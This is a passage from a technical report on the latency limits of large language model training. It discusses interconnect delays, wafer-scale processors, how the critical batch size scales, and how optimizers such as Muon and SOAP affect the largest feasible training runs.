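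With both changes, developers could train efficiently above the present wall of 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The closed-form calculation puts the latency limit on efficient runs higher, at 3 × 10³² FLOP after a tenfold cut. The simulator's result is probably lower because its example network has 10 microseconds of latency inside a node, about twice the network allowance in the 9-microsecond floor.

### Why a tenfold cut is near the limit

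A tenfold cut would bring the floor down to 900 nanoseconds. That is only several times as long as a GPU takes to fetch a number from its main memory, and the hardware would have to finish both the multiplication and an all-reduce between machines in that time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore call 900 nanoseconds a generous lower bound. Recent progress has been far slower than a tenfold cut would require. The start-up delay fell by at most a tenth between Nvidia's 2017 and 2022 chips.

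Distance also sets a limit. If half of the 900 nanoseconds is available for the network, a signal in optical fibre can travel about 90 metres. In an all-reduce, partial sums have to reach the device that adds them and the totals have to come back, so the chips that share a multiplication would have to be within about 45 metres of that device, even if switches and software took no time.

Optical links carry a lot of data over longer distances than copper cables can, so they could help engineers connect more chips at high speed, but the signals don't arrive any sooner. Photonic processors use light for the arithmetic itself. In their review, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) judge that photonic computing is not yet ready for production at frontier scale.

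Because the wall depends on the square of the latency floor, cutting the floor tenfold would raise the wall a hundredfold, to about 2.3 × 10³³ FLOP. Developers would struggle to use that much compute, because a run at the new wall would process about 88 quadrillion tokens, more than four times the top of Epoch AI's estimate of the data available by 2030. Cost would stop them even earlier. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, a run of 5 × 10³¹ FLOP would cost nearly $50 trillion, not far below Epoch AI's figure of $60 trillion for annual labour income worldwide. Future chips will do more arithmetic per dollar, but they would have to do far more to make such a run affordable.

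### Linking more chips at high speed

The simplest way to avoid slow connections between nodes is to put more GPUs in each fast group. Nvidia's H100 SuperPOD links 32 nodes, or 256 GPUs, and gives each node 4.5 times as much network bandwidth as an ordinary cluster does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work out what this does to the minimum sizes behind the efficient-scaling limit:

1. The smallest square of weights that a node can handle efficiently shrinks from about 26,400 on a side to 5,900, so about 20 times as many nodes can share each matrix.
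2. Each copy of the model then has so many GPUs that its weights and gradients fit in their on-chip memory.
3. The GPUs no longer have to reread the weights from main memory for every microbatch, so a node can work on 16 tokens at a time instead of about 590.

Bandwidth alone would then allow a multiplication to take as little as 0.14 microseconds. But latency becomes the limit long before multiplications get that fast, at a training compute of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

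Even that figure assumes that the fast network connects every GPU. At 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, each weight matrix would have to span thousands of nodes, far more than the 32 in a SuperPOD, so many of the sums would still cross slower links.

Newer racks have the same problem. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 Blackwell GPUs. The 2,000 GPUs that share each multiplication in Epoch AI's example form a grid of roughly 45 by 45. One rack could hold a whole row, but each column would then span about 45 racks. To keep all the sums inside one group, engineers would have to link all 2,000 GPUs.

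### Adding up partial sums faster

Engineers can also change how the chips combine their results. In Epoch AI's 16-node example, sending data up and down the tree takes 40 of the 50 microseconds per multiplication.

Epoch AI suggests a mesh with a direct connection between every pair of nodes. Each of the 16 nodes could then add up a sixteenth of the results. It would collect its share of the partial sums from the other 15 nodes and send them the totals, which takes two exchanges however many nodes there are. At 5 microseconds per exchange, the trips between nodes would take 10 microseconds instead of 40. The number of links grows quickly, though, from 120 for 16 nodes to almost 500,000 for a thousand, and each node has to divide its bandwidth among all its links.

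Network switches could also do the adding, so that each GPU sends its numbers once and receives the totals once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mention in a footnote that this roughly halves the bandwidth an all-reduce needs from each GPU.

In their formula for the efficient-scaling limit, halving the traffic halves the side of the smallest efficient square of weights. The shortest efficient multiplication then takes a quarter as long, about 26 microseconds instead of 104, and the limit rises sixteenfold, from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This assumes that the switches add up all the partial sums that cross between nodes and that bandwidth remains the bottleneck.

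The next table shows estimates of how these changes would affect the latency wall. The first row is Epoch AI's result. The other rows apply its formula to different networks, with 0.6 microseconds per NVLink hop and 45 GPUs in each all-reduce.

| How the GPUs combine their partial sums | Time per multiplication (microseconds) | Wall for a nine-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree across 16 nodes | 50 | 7 × 10³⁰ |
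| Direct links between the 16 nodes | 21 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| One large NVLink group, GPUs add along a tree | 15 | 5 × 10³¹ |
| One large NVLink group, switches add | 9 | 1 × 10³² |

The lower rows are somewhat too high, because a larger run would need more GPUs in each all-reduce. They also assume that a hop in a group of 2,000 GPUs is as fast as one in a group of eight.

In the last row, starting the multiplication and launching the all-reduce account for 7.4 of the roughly 9 microseconds. Better wiring would hardly help beyond this point, so further gains have to come from software and from how GPUs start work. The tuned all-reduce took only 2.3 microseconds, and Meta says its own communication software saved tens of microseconds, which suggests there is room to improve.

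### Processors that keep the model on the chip

Some processors store the model's weights in memory on the processor itself instead of in separate memory chips. Those made by Groq have only about 230 megabytes each, so Llama 3 70B would fill more than 300 of them even at one byte per weight. But this memory can transfer up to 80 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 for an H100.

Erdil reports that Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips, despite having 24 times the memory bandwidth. In his simple model, the time per token falls only with the cube root of memory bandwidth when developers choose the best number of chips, so 24 times the bandwidth makes serving about 2.9 times as fast. Delays between chips account for the rest. Patel and Singh call memory the decisive constraint on language-model hardware, which agrees with Erdil's results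 for long texts, but he finds that latency matters more for short ones.

Cerebras, another US company, removes many of the connections between chips by making one processor out of a whole silicon wafer, which other manufacturers cut into many chips. Its current version, the WSE-3, has about 900,000 small cores in a grid of 762 by 1,172 and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MeshRT*). Each core has about 48 kilobytes of that memory and exchanges data only with its neighbours.

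A message between distant cores on this grid has to pass through all the cores in between, unlike in the kind of mesh that Epoch AI has in mind. Going from corner to corner takes about 1,900 hops. *WaferLLM* (2025), which presents software for running language models on these processors, gives a top clock speed of 1.1 gigahertz for the previous version, the WSE-2. If each hop takes one clock cycle at that speed, a message makes this trip in about 1.8 microseconds.

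The cores also start work differently from a GPU. Each follows a schedule loaded in advance and begins its next task when the data arrive. The delay returns if the cores need a decision from the host computer that controls the wafer, because a round trip takes about 7,000 cycles, or roughly 6 microseconds at the WSE-2's speed. Tests by He and colleagues found that such round trips took up 65% to 78% of the time per step. Their system, MeshRT, builds these decisions into the schedules instead. In their tests, its latency was 4.5 to 7 times lower than that of standard software on Nvidia's H200.

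Companies sell these processors mainly for inference. Cerebras' *The Year of Latency Debt* (2026), a marketing post, promotes them for coding assistants and other uses that need quick answers. Cerebras says that OpenAI has bought 750 megawatts of computing capacity from it, and that Nvidia paid $20 billion for Groq's technology and staff.

Patel and Singh still describe GPUs as the workhorse for training, and they cite an estimate that GPUs bring in about 80% of AI chip revenue. But competition is growing. Google released its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, in November 2025, and Amazon began shipping its Trainium3 chip a month later. Cerebras, a rival chipmaker, says Ironwood is four times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs at inference, but that claim doesn't cover the minimum time per training step.

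### Estimating the floor from inference speeds

Dividing the time per token by the number of layers gives a rough upper limit on the time per layer for these systems, as it did for PaLM. The table converts this limit into a latency wall for a 100-layer model trained for three months with 4 million tokens per batch, assuming that the backward pass takes as long as the forward pass.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | Layers | Time per layer, one pass (microseconds) | Implied wall (FLOP) |
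|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs, Llama 3 70B | 150 | 80 | 83 | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| Groq, Llama 3 70B | 300–450 | 80 | 28–42 | 4 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³¹ |
| Wafer-scale processor, smaller models | 1,900–3,800 | 32 (assumed) | 8–16 | 3 × 10³¹ to 1 × 10³² |

The Groq speeds are the fastest Nvidia provider's speed multiplied by Erdil's factor of two to three. The wafer-scale speeds come from a comparison by He and colleagues, in which MeshRT added 25 to 40 microseconds per token to *WaferLLM*'s time, an increase of 7.6% to 9.5%. *WaferLLM* must therefore have taken between about 260 and 530 microseconds per token. The layer count is that of Llama 3 8B, which is similar in size to the smallest model He and colleagues tested.

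Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's floor implies 18 microseconds per layer in each pass. Groq's chips took about twice as long, while the wafer-scale processor ranged from slightly faster to about twice as fast. This comparison puts the real systems at a disadvantage, because a standard layer has four multiplications in a row and the simplified layer behind the floor has two. Per multiplication, the wafer-scale processor took about 2 to 4 microseconds, compared with the assumed 9, which is well short of a tenfold cut.

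Speculative decoding could make these estimates too optimistic, because it produces more than one token per pass. He and colleagues report that OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. If that model had 100 layers, each layer would take at most 13 microseconds per pass, but if each pass produced two tokens on average, the limit would be 27 microseconds. OpenAI's figure of more than 1,000 tokens per second for Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware, has the same problem.

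### From inference to training

Much of the difficulty that MeshRT addresses comes from users' inference requests starting and finishing at different times. Training avoids this because a training batch has a fixed size, so engineers can plan nearly the whole step in advance. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, since the expert each token needs is determined only during the step.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. At one byte per weight, Falcon-180B would fit on five WSE-3s for inference, but the 765 gigabytes it needed during training would need 18. The chips must also store each layer's inputs until the backward pass uses them to compute gradients.

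At the wall, though, there would be more than enough on-chip memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model has 440 trillion parameters and 100 layers. At one byte per number, its weights and gradients take about 880 terabytes, and the stored inputs for 4 million tokens take about 1,500 terabytes more. The run needs around a billion H100s for its arithmetic alone. Their on-chip caches, at about 50 megabytes each, could hold this data some 20 times over.

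The harder problem is that the model would no longer fit on one wafer. Each weight matrix would contain about 2.2 trillion numbers and fill 50 WSE-3s, so the partial sums would have to travel between wafers after nearly every multiplication. These processors are fast at inference because delays within a wafer are short, but the floor for a training run of this size would depend on the links between wafers.

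## How large can a batch grow before extra tokens are wasted?

For a language model with about a billion parameters, extra tokens start to be wasted once a batch exceeds roughly 1 million tokens. Larger models can use larger batches, but published estimates of how quickly the limit rises differ widely. Because the latency wall depends on the square of the batch size, these estimates put it anywhere from 7 × 10³¹ to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP for a three-month run.

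### Signal and noise in a gradient

Ideally, each training step would use the gradient, or slope, of the loss over all the text a model could learn from. Chips can't process that much text every step, so they estimate the gradient from a batch. Each token's gradient is partly signal, which points towards lower loss on text in general, and partly noise, which reflects the peculiarities of that token. Averaging over B tokens keeps the signal and divides the variance of the noise by B.

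McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much progress a step can make with a noisy estimate. A step of size ε changes the loss by about

−s × ε + ½ × (c + n/B) × ε².

Here s is the squared length of the true gradient, c measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction, and n measures how much the noise in a single token's gradient adds. The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting. Noise raises that cost, so a small batch calls for small steps. The best step size is s/(c + n/B), and using it gives

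progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B).

With an infinitely large batch, a step would make the maximum progress, s²/(2c). The gradient noise scale, B_noise = n/c, is the batch size at which a step makes half that progress. A batch a hundredth of that size makes about 1% of the maximum, and a batch a hundred times that size makes 99%.

A simpler version of the noise scale, which ignores curvature, is the variance of one token's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If this ratio is 1 million, averaging over a batch of 10,000 tokens leaves noise ten times as long as the true gradient. The two are equally long in a batch of 1 million tokens, and the noise is only a tenth as long in a batch of 100 million. Two different batches of 100 million tokens would give almost the same gradient, so there would be little point in processing both.

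### Trading tokens for steps

Averaged over a whole run, the formula gives the number of steps and tokens that a model needs to reach a given loss:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit/B)

tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B_crit).

The critical batch size, B_crit, is the minimum number of tokens divided by the minimum number of steps. It should roughly equal the average noise scale over the run.

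| Batch size | Progress per step (share of maximum) | Steps needed (multiple of minimum) | Tokens needed (multiple of minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the critical size | 33% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Critical size | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the critical size | 67% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ten times the critical size | 91% | 1.1 | 11 |

The benefit of a larger batch shrinks gradually. Doubling the batch from half the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by a third, and the next doubling cuts it by a quarter.

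At the latency wall, a developer has no time for more steps, so only the progress per step matters. Increasing the batch to ten times the critical size would allow a model 1.8 times as large as the critical size allows, but would take 18 times as much arithmetic. Even an infinitely large batch could only double the model's size. The wall therefore rises with the square of the batch size only while the batch is well below the critical size.

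Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count every token in the batch as fully useful. If the critical batch size were exactly their 4 million tokens, a model trained at the latency wall would learn only as much as it would from an efficient run on half the tokens. The largest model that could be trained properly at the wall would then be half the size they calculate.

### Measuring the critical batch size

Researchers find the critical batch size by training the same model many times with different batch sizes. For each size, they search for the best learning rate and record how many steps and tokens the model needs to reach a target loss. They then fit the trade-off curve to the results. Measuring the noise scale takes much less compute because one training run is enough.

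McCandlish and colleagues compared the two on tasks including image classification, video games and language modelling. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a simple image-reconstruction model, to at least 10 million observations, for OpenAI's Dota 2 agents. The second figure is a lower bound because they didn't have the resources for the full set of runs.

The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within a factor of ten. It was much too low for two models that learned to reproduce images, and too high for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The derivation makes, in the paper's words, "many unfounded assumptions", so the support for it comes from the experiments. The only language model tested was a single-layer LSTM, an older type of network than the Transformer, so the results are weak evidence about how large a batch a modern model can use.

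In these experiments, the critical batch size typically rose at least tenfold during training, because the gradient shrinks as a model improves while its noise stays about the same. At a given loss, model size had little effect on the critical batch size. Larger models could use larger batches only because they eventually reached a lower loss.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried to resolve seemingly contradictory findings about large batches in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. One worry was that large batches produce models that do worse on new data. According to McCandlish and colleagues, the study found no sign of this when researchers tuned the training settings properly. Lee and Jaggi (2020) later found the same general relationship between batch size and number of steps across various datasets, networks and optimizers in *Understanding the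 Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*.

### Three growth laws

A run at the latency wall would train a model hundreds of thousands of times as large as those in published batch-size experiments. Estimates of the wall therefore depend on a growth law, a formula for how the critical batch size rises with the size of the run.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive their baseline law from the theoretical argument that the critical batch size should be inversely proportional to a model's reducible loss, the part that training can remove. As this loss shrinks, the model's predictions match real text more closely, so it takes more tokens to detect the remaining errors and work out how to adjust the parameters. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the reducible loss of a model that follows the Chinchilla rule falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of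 the number of parameters. The batch should therefore grow as that cube root, which is the same as the sixth root of training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph start from a batch of about 4.2 million tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, to match GPT-3.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a steeper law in 2024, based on training runs. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that now covers DeepSeek's work, gives the law as

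B = 0.2920 × C^0.3271,

where C is training compute. DeepSeek's scaling experiments used between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, that corresponds to models of about 30 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

The law describes the batch size that gives the lowest loss, which may be smaller than the critical batch size. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that DeepSeek trained many of its models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and they doubt that batches could grow as fast for models that follow the rule.

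Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained five models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tried batches from about 33,000 to 8 million tokens and defined the critical batch size as the size at which a model needs 20% more tokens than with a small batch. This size rose from about 380,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.

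They then varied data and model size separately. With the amount of data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, a model eight times as large could use a batch only about 20% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, the critical batch size rose as they trained on more data, much as it had when both grew together. Growing a model by adding layers had the same effect as making it wider. They concluded that the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens, D:

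B = 17.75 × D^0.47.

This is Epoch AI's version, with both quantities in tokens. The original has a constant of 22.91 because it measures batches in sequences of 512 tokens and data in millions of tokens. (One caption in the original gives the unit as billions, but the forecasts in the table below it are correct only for millions.)

The measured effect of model size is fairly consistent with the reducible-loss argument. In the Hoffmann formula, making a model eight times as large on the same data removes about a quarter of its reducible loss. This should raise the critical batch size by about 35%, compared with the 20% that Zhang and colleagues measured. Estimates differ more on how batch size depends on the amount of data. If parameters and tokens grow together, the batch grows as D^0.33 under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's law and as about D^0.65 under DeepSeek's. The exponent of 0.47 from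 Zhang and colleagues lies between the two.

The next table shows the batch size that each law gives for three training runs.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Cube-root law (tokens) | Zhang and colleagues' law (tokens) | DeepSeek's law (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' largest model (1.2 billion parameters) | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 million | 1.4 million | 1.2 million |
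| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 million | 14 million | 32 million |
| Dense model with 440 trillion parameters | 2.3 × 10³¹ | 87 million | 550 million | 5.3 billion |

The three laws predict nearly the same limit for a model with about a billion parameters, the scale at which experiments exist. Their predictions differ by a factor of five at the size of Falcon-180B and by a factor of 60 at the original latency wall. Falcon-180B was trained with a batch of 4.2 million tokens, below all three predicted limits, so its training run can't be used to tell which law is right.

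### What the laws do to the limits

Epoch AI estimates the wall at about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP if batch size and depth both grow as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect. The steeper laws raise both this wall and the efficient-scaling limit, because larger batches reduce the number of steps and give chips more tokens to share.

| Growth law | Batch growth for ten times the tokens | Efficient-scaling limit (FLOP) | Latency wall (FLOP) | Batch size at the wall (tokens) |
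|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube root of parameters | 2.2 times | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10³¹ | about 100 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.0 times | 3 × 10³⁰ | about 3 × 10³⁴ | about 3 billion |
| DeepSeek | 4.5 times | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁶ | about 70 billion |

The walls for the cube-root and DeepSeek laws are published estimates. The wall for Zhang and colleagues' law comes from applying the same method, with depth following the trend in the Hoffmann models:

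1. A model with 16 quadrillion parameters trains on about 310 quadrillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule.
2. The law gives a batch of 17.75 × (3.1 × 10¹⁷)^0.47, or about 3 billion tokens, so the run takes about 105 million steps.
3. The depth trend gives about 2,100 layers. At four multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 75 milliseconds.
4. The steps together take about 7.9 million seconds, or three months.
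5. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The result depends on the starting depth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, while the Hoffmann trend gives about 70 for a model of that size. Starting from 100 layers would lower the result to about 1 × 10³⁴.

The exponent matters more. Zhang and colleagues report that it falls from 0.48 to 0.44 as the share of extra tokens they tolerate rises from 10% to 50%. With the same batch size at 25 billion tokens, an exponent of 0.42 instead of 0.47 would lower the wall about sevenfold. This small difference has a large effect because the calculation uses about 13 million times as many tokens as their largest run.

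DeepSeek's law has to be extrapolated even further, because the wall of 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP is 10 quadrillion times the largest budget in DeepSeek's scaling experiments. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use only the law's exponent and keep their own starting point of 4 million tokens, whereas DeepSeek's constant would give 14 million tokens at the same scale. Using that constant and taking depth from the Hoffmann trend would raise the wall another hundredfold, to about 4 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

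Their two methods also give different estimates of how much DeepSeek's law would raise the efficient-scaling limit. Their formula gives an increase of about three orders of magnitude, while their simulator, which produced the figure in the table, gives slightly more than five. They call the simulator's result "rather optimistic".

None of the laws removes the latency wall completely. If depth grows at the Hoffmann rate, batch size would have to grow at least as fast as the 1.27 power of the number of parameters to keep up with both the extra tokens and the extra layers, but even DeepSeek's law implies a power of only 0.65.

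If Zhang and colleagues' law holds at the scale of the worked example, though, developers would run out of data and money long before they reached the higher latency walls. The run in that example needs about 16 times as many tokens as the top of Epoch AI's estimate of the data available by 2030. Even stopping at its efficient-scaling limit of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than $3 trillion at 2024 rental prices.

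Their law also reduces the extra time needed to train on more data. With a fixed batch size and depth following the Hoffmann trend, training on 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 lowers the wall to about a quarter of its height. If the batch can grow with the data, the same change only halves it. The wall therefore limits developers less if they prefer to train small models for longer.

### How much waste is acceptable?

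The critical batch size depends partly on how it is defined. McCandlish and colleagues place it where a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens, while Zhang and colleagues allow only 20% more than the minimum. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the same fitted curve gives 1.3 million tokens under the stricter definition and 5.7 million under the looser one. Moving from the smaller batch to the larger would cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.7 but require about 1.6 times as many tokens.

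A developer near the latency wall might well accept that trade, because otherwise idle chips can process the extra tokens, but a developer short of data would not. The looser definition is therefore better for estimating the absolute limit on training compute, and the stricter one is better for runs that have to use data and chips efficiently.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly support the idea that the critical batch size grows with data, but they don't settle the exponent. *Power Lines*, a 2025 study of batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small), describes the critical batch size as a power law in the amount of data. It used a more thorough procedure, which trains models of several sizes on 10, 20, 80, 320 or more tokens per parameter, with several batch sizes each, and then works out the critical batch size at a range of losses.

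A critical batch size that grows as a power of the data fits with the reducible-loss argument. If tokens per parameter stay fixed, the reducible loss also falls as a power of the data, so the critical batch size must be a power of the reducible loss. In the theory behind the cube-root law, this power is −1. Zhang and colleagues' exponent of 0.47 would make it about −1.4.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) suggests that the limit can be higher than their law predicts. With 10.4 billion training tokens, batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens gave final losses within 0.001 of one another, and a batch of 2 million was within 0.004. The critical batch size was therefore above 2 million tokens for that much data, whereas the law gives about 0.9 million. The comparison is rough because the study measured the final loss, not the extra tokens needed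 to reach a target, and used a different kind of optimizer, which can change how large a batch is useful.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the trade-off curve between tokens and steps no longer describes current training runs, and that the mechanism behind the critical batch size no longer holds. It proposes a different curve and a schedule that changes the batch size during training. The schedule improved models in the paper's experiments. If the paper is right, the cube-root law and Zhang and colleagues' law both have a weaker basis, because the first starts from the theory the paper disputes, by McCandlish and colleagues, and the second from a curve of the same form.

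*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used Zhang and colleagues' law to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, up to six times as many as in the largest run used to derive the law. The team kept its batches at least 20% below the predicted limit, which was safe but meant the runs couldn't show whether that limit was too low.

There is less evidence on batch size for mixture-of-experts models. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's square-root rule, a model with 64 experts could use a batch eight times as large for the same training compute. Zhang and colleagues' law, which is based on data, gives a smaller increase. If developers used 20 tokens for every parameter in the whole model, 64 experts would mean eight times as many parameters and tokens for the same compute, and the batch could grow by 8^0.47, or about 2.7 times. But Zhang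 and colleagues trained only dense models, so their law may not apply to mixture-of-experts models.

The batch sizes known for large mixture-of-experts models are weak evidence of the critical size. DeepSeek's law gives about 55 million tokens for GPT-4's estimated training compute, close to the unconfirmed figure of 60 million, but a developer may choose a batch above or below the critical size. Nvidia's test on a 2-trillion-parameter model in 2026 used batches of about 100 million tokens, but it measured how fast the chips ran, not how much the model learned from each batch.

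Epoch AI suspects that leading companies already have their own unpublished laws for how the critical batch size grows. Measuring the critical batch size of a single model takes many training runs, each with a different batch size and learning rate, so few other organisations could afford to do it for a model of even 100 billion parameters.

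## Can a different optimizer make larger batches useful?

A different optimizer can make larger batches somewhat more useful, but no practical one has yet raised the critical batch size enough to move the latency wall far. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. Muon, a recent alternative to the standard AdamW, reaches the same loss with 10% to 15% fewer tokens, but most of that reduction seems to occur at every batch size, not only at large ones. A method that needs far more computation has cut the number of steps more than fivefold, but each of those steps contains a long sequence of smaller steps.

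### Why a perfect gradient still allows only a small step

Larger batches reduce noise in the gradient, but the curvature of the loss also limits each step. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is 50x² + ½y². The slopes are 100x and y. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, subtracts the learning rate times the slope from each parameter. At a learning rate of 0.019, each step multiplies x by −0.9 and y by 0.981, so y needs about 120 steps to shrink tenfold. At any learning rate above 0.02, x would move further from zero with every step. These slopes contain no noise, so a larger batch could not shorten the run.

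Dividing each slope by the curvature in its direction (100 for x and 1 for y) would take both parameters to the minimum in one step. This is Newton's method, and optimizers that use curvature are called second-order. For a real model, the number of entries in the full table of curvatures is the square of the number of parameters, or about 3 × 10²² for Falcon-180B. Because of this size, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that second-order methods will ever be practical for frontier runs. They add that curvature can be tiny or negative, which makes dividing by it unsafe without precautions. But they think critical batch sizes could rise greatly if the methods did work.

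Rescaling by curvature also amplifies noise. In the example, Newton's method moves y about 50 times as far as gradient descent for the same slope, so an error in that slope causes an error in the step that is about 50 times as large. Curvature information therefore helps most when batches are large. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) proves that on some two-parameter problems, gradient descent works better with the smallest batches and Newton's method works better with the largest, even when each uses its best settings.

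They also tested how much the sharpest directions matter in a small language model with about 85 million weights in its hidden layers. Starting from checkpoints of a run with 128,000 tokens per batch, they raised the batch to 2 million tokens, which made the loss worse than in a run that kept the small batch. When they used the large batch but kept making small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest directions, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss for most of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3%.

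### Raising the learning rate

The oldest way to use a larger batch is to take larger steps. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet in an hour using the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by κ when the batch grows κ times. One large step then changes the model's weights about as much as κ small steps would, as long as the slope of the loss barely changes over those small steps. The slope changes quickly early in training, so they added a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value.

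The rule fails once the learning rate reaches the limit that curvature sets (0.02 in the example). A more cautious rule multiplies the learning rate by the square root of κ, which keeps the random part of each update the same size. The Nvidia study *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) used this rule because it is safer for very large increases in batch size.

Neither rule is reliable. Dang and colleagues tried 216 combinations of rules for a language model trained with Muon. Square-root scaling worked best at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens per batch, but at 1 million and 2 million it was better to keep the learning rate fixed and increase the weight decay. A curvature limit would make the best learning rate stop rising as batches grow, though other explanations are possible.

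### LARS and LAMB

LARS and LAMB rescale the update for each layer so that its size is proportional to the size of the layer's weights:

new weights = weights − η × (length of weights / length of update) × update,

where η is the learning rate and a matrix's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a layer's weights have a length of 10 and its update has a length of 0.1, the optimizer multiplies the update by 100. This prevents a layer with unusually large gradients from forcing a small learning rate on all the others. LARS starts from momentum, a running average of past gradients, and LAMB starts from the update that Adam would make. Both are cheap, since they add only two sums per layer and, when chips share a layer, a very small all-reduce.

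LAMB became known for training BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, in 76 minutes. But *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) found that standard momentum and Adam could match or beat LARS and LAMB at the same large batch sizes. The earlier comparisons were unfair to the standard methods. Any claim that a new optimizer tolerates larger batches is open to the same objection unless the researchers retuned the old one at every batch size.

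### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Adam, the basis of AdamW, already rescales each weight separately. It keeps a running average M of the gradient and a running average V of its square, and updates each weight by

W ← W − η × M / √V.

AdamW adds weight decay to Adam. In the two-parameter example, Adam would handle the difference in steepness between x and y well, because each direction belongs to a single parameter. It does worse when the loss depends steeply on x + y and only weakly on x − y. The steep part then dominates the slopes for both parameters, and rescaling each slope separately cannot adjust the step along x + y independently of the step along x − y.

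Shampoo looks for such mixtures within each weight matrix. For a matrix W with gradient G, it keeps two tables:

L ← L + GGᵀ

R ← R + GᵀG

W ← W − η × L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4).

Here Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped. L records which rows of the gradient tend to vary together, and R does the same for columns, so the final line shrinks the update in directions where gradients have been large. This only approximates curvature, but it uses far fewer numbers than the full table.

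SOAP uses the same tables to find the directions themselves, as two rotation matrices Q_L and Q_R. It rotates the gradient into those directions, runs Adam there and rotates the result back:

W ← W − η × Q_L × Adam(Q_Lᵀ G Q_R) × Q_Rᵀ.

Muon keeps no tables. It averages the gradients into M and then orthogonalises M. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a set of stretches (its singular values) and another rotation. Muon sets all the stretches to about 1, so the update moves equally far in every direction the gradient contains:

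W ← W − η × orthogonalised M.

Computing the stretches directly would be slow, so Muon repeats a short calculation that pushes them all towards 1:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

With the constants in one common implementation (a = 3.4445, b = −4.775, c = 2.0315), a stretch of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then stays between 0.7 and 1.2. Shampoo without memory of past gradients gives the same update as Muon without momentum.

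### What the new optimizers cost

Muon needs little memory and time, while SOAP needs much more of both. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares them on a model with 760 million parameters.

| Optimizer | Memory for optimizer state (AdamW = 1) | Time per step (AdamW = 1) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 1 | 2.847 |
| Muon | 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.806 |
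| SOAP | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.791 |

SOAP uses most of its memory to store L, R and the two rotation matrices. One feed-forward matrix in the 8-billion-parameter dense model that Khona and colleagues used measures 4,096 by 21,504, or 88 million weights. AdamW stores two numbers for each weight and Muon stores one. SOAP also stores two per weight, and L, R and the rotation matrices bring its total for this feed-forward matrix to about 1.1 billion numbers.

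These optimizers do their extra work once per step, so its share of the total falls as batches grow, but it rises with the width of the model. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model at the wall, each matrix has about 2.2 trillion weights. If one side is four times as long as the other, five rounds of Muon's calculation would add about 70% to the arithmetic of a step with 4 million tokens.

At the wall, that arithmetic matters less than the delays, because most chips are idle anyway. Each round contains three matrix multiplications that run one after another. Different layers can update at the same time, but the first layer's gradient arrives last and the next step needs that layer first, so its update always lengthens the step. Five rounds add 15 multiplications to the 400 in the step, which would lower the wall by about 7%. Khona and colleagues used 16 rounds, which would lower it by about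 20%.

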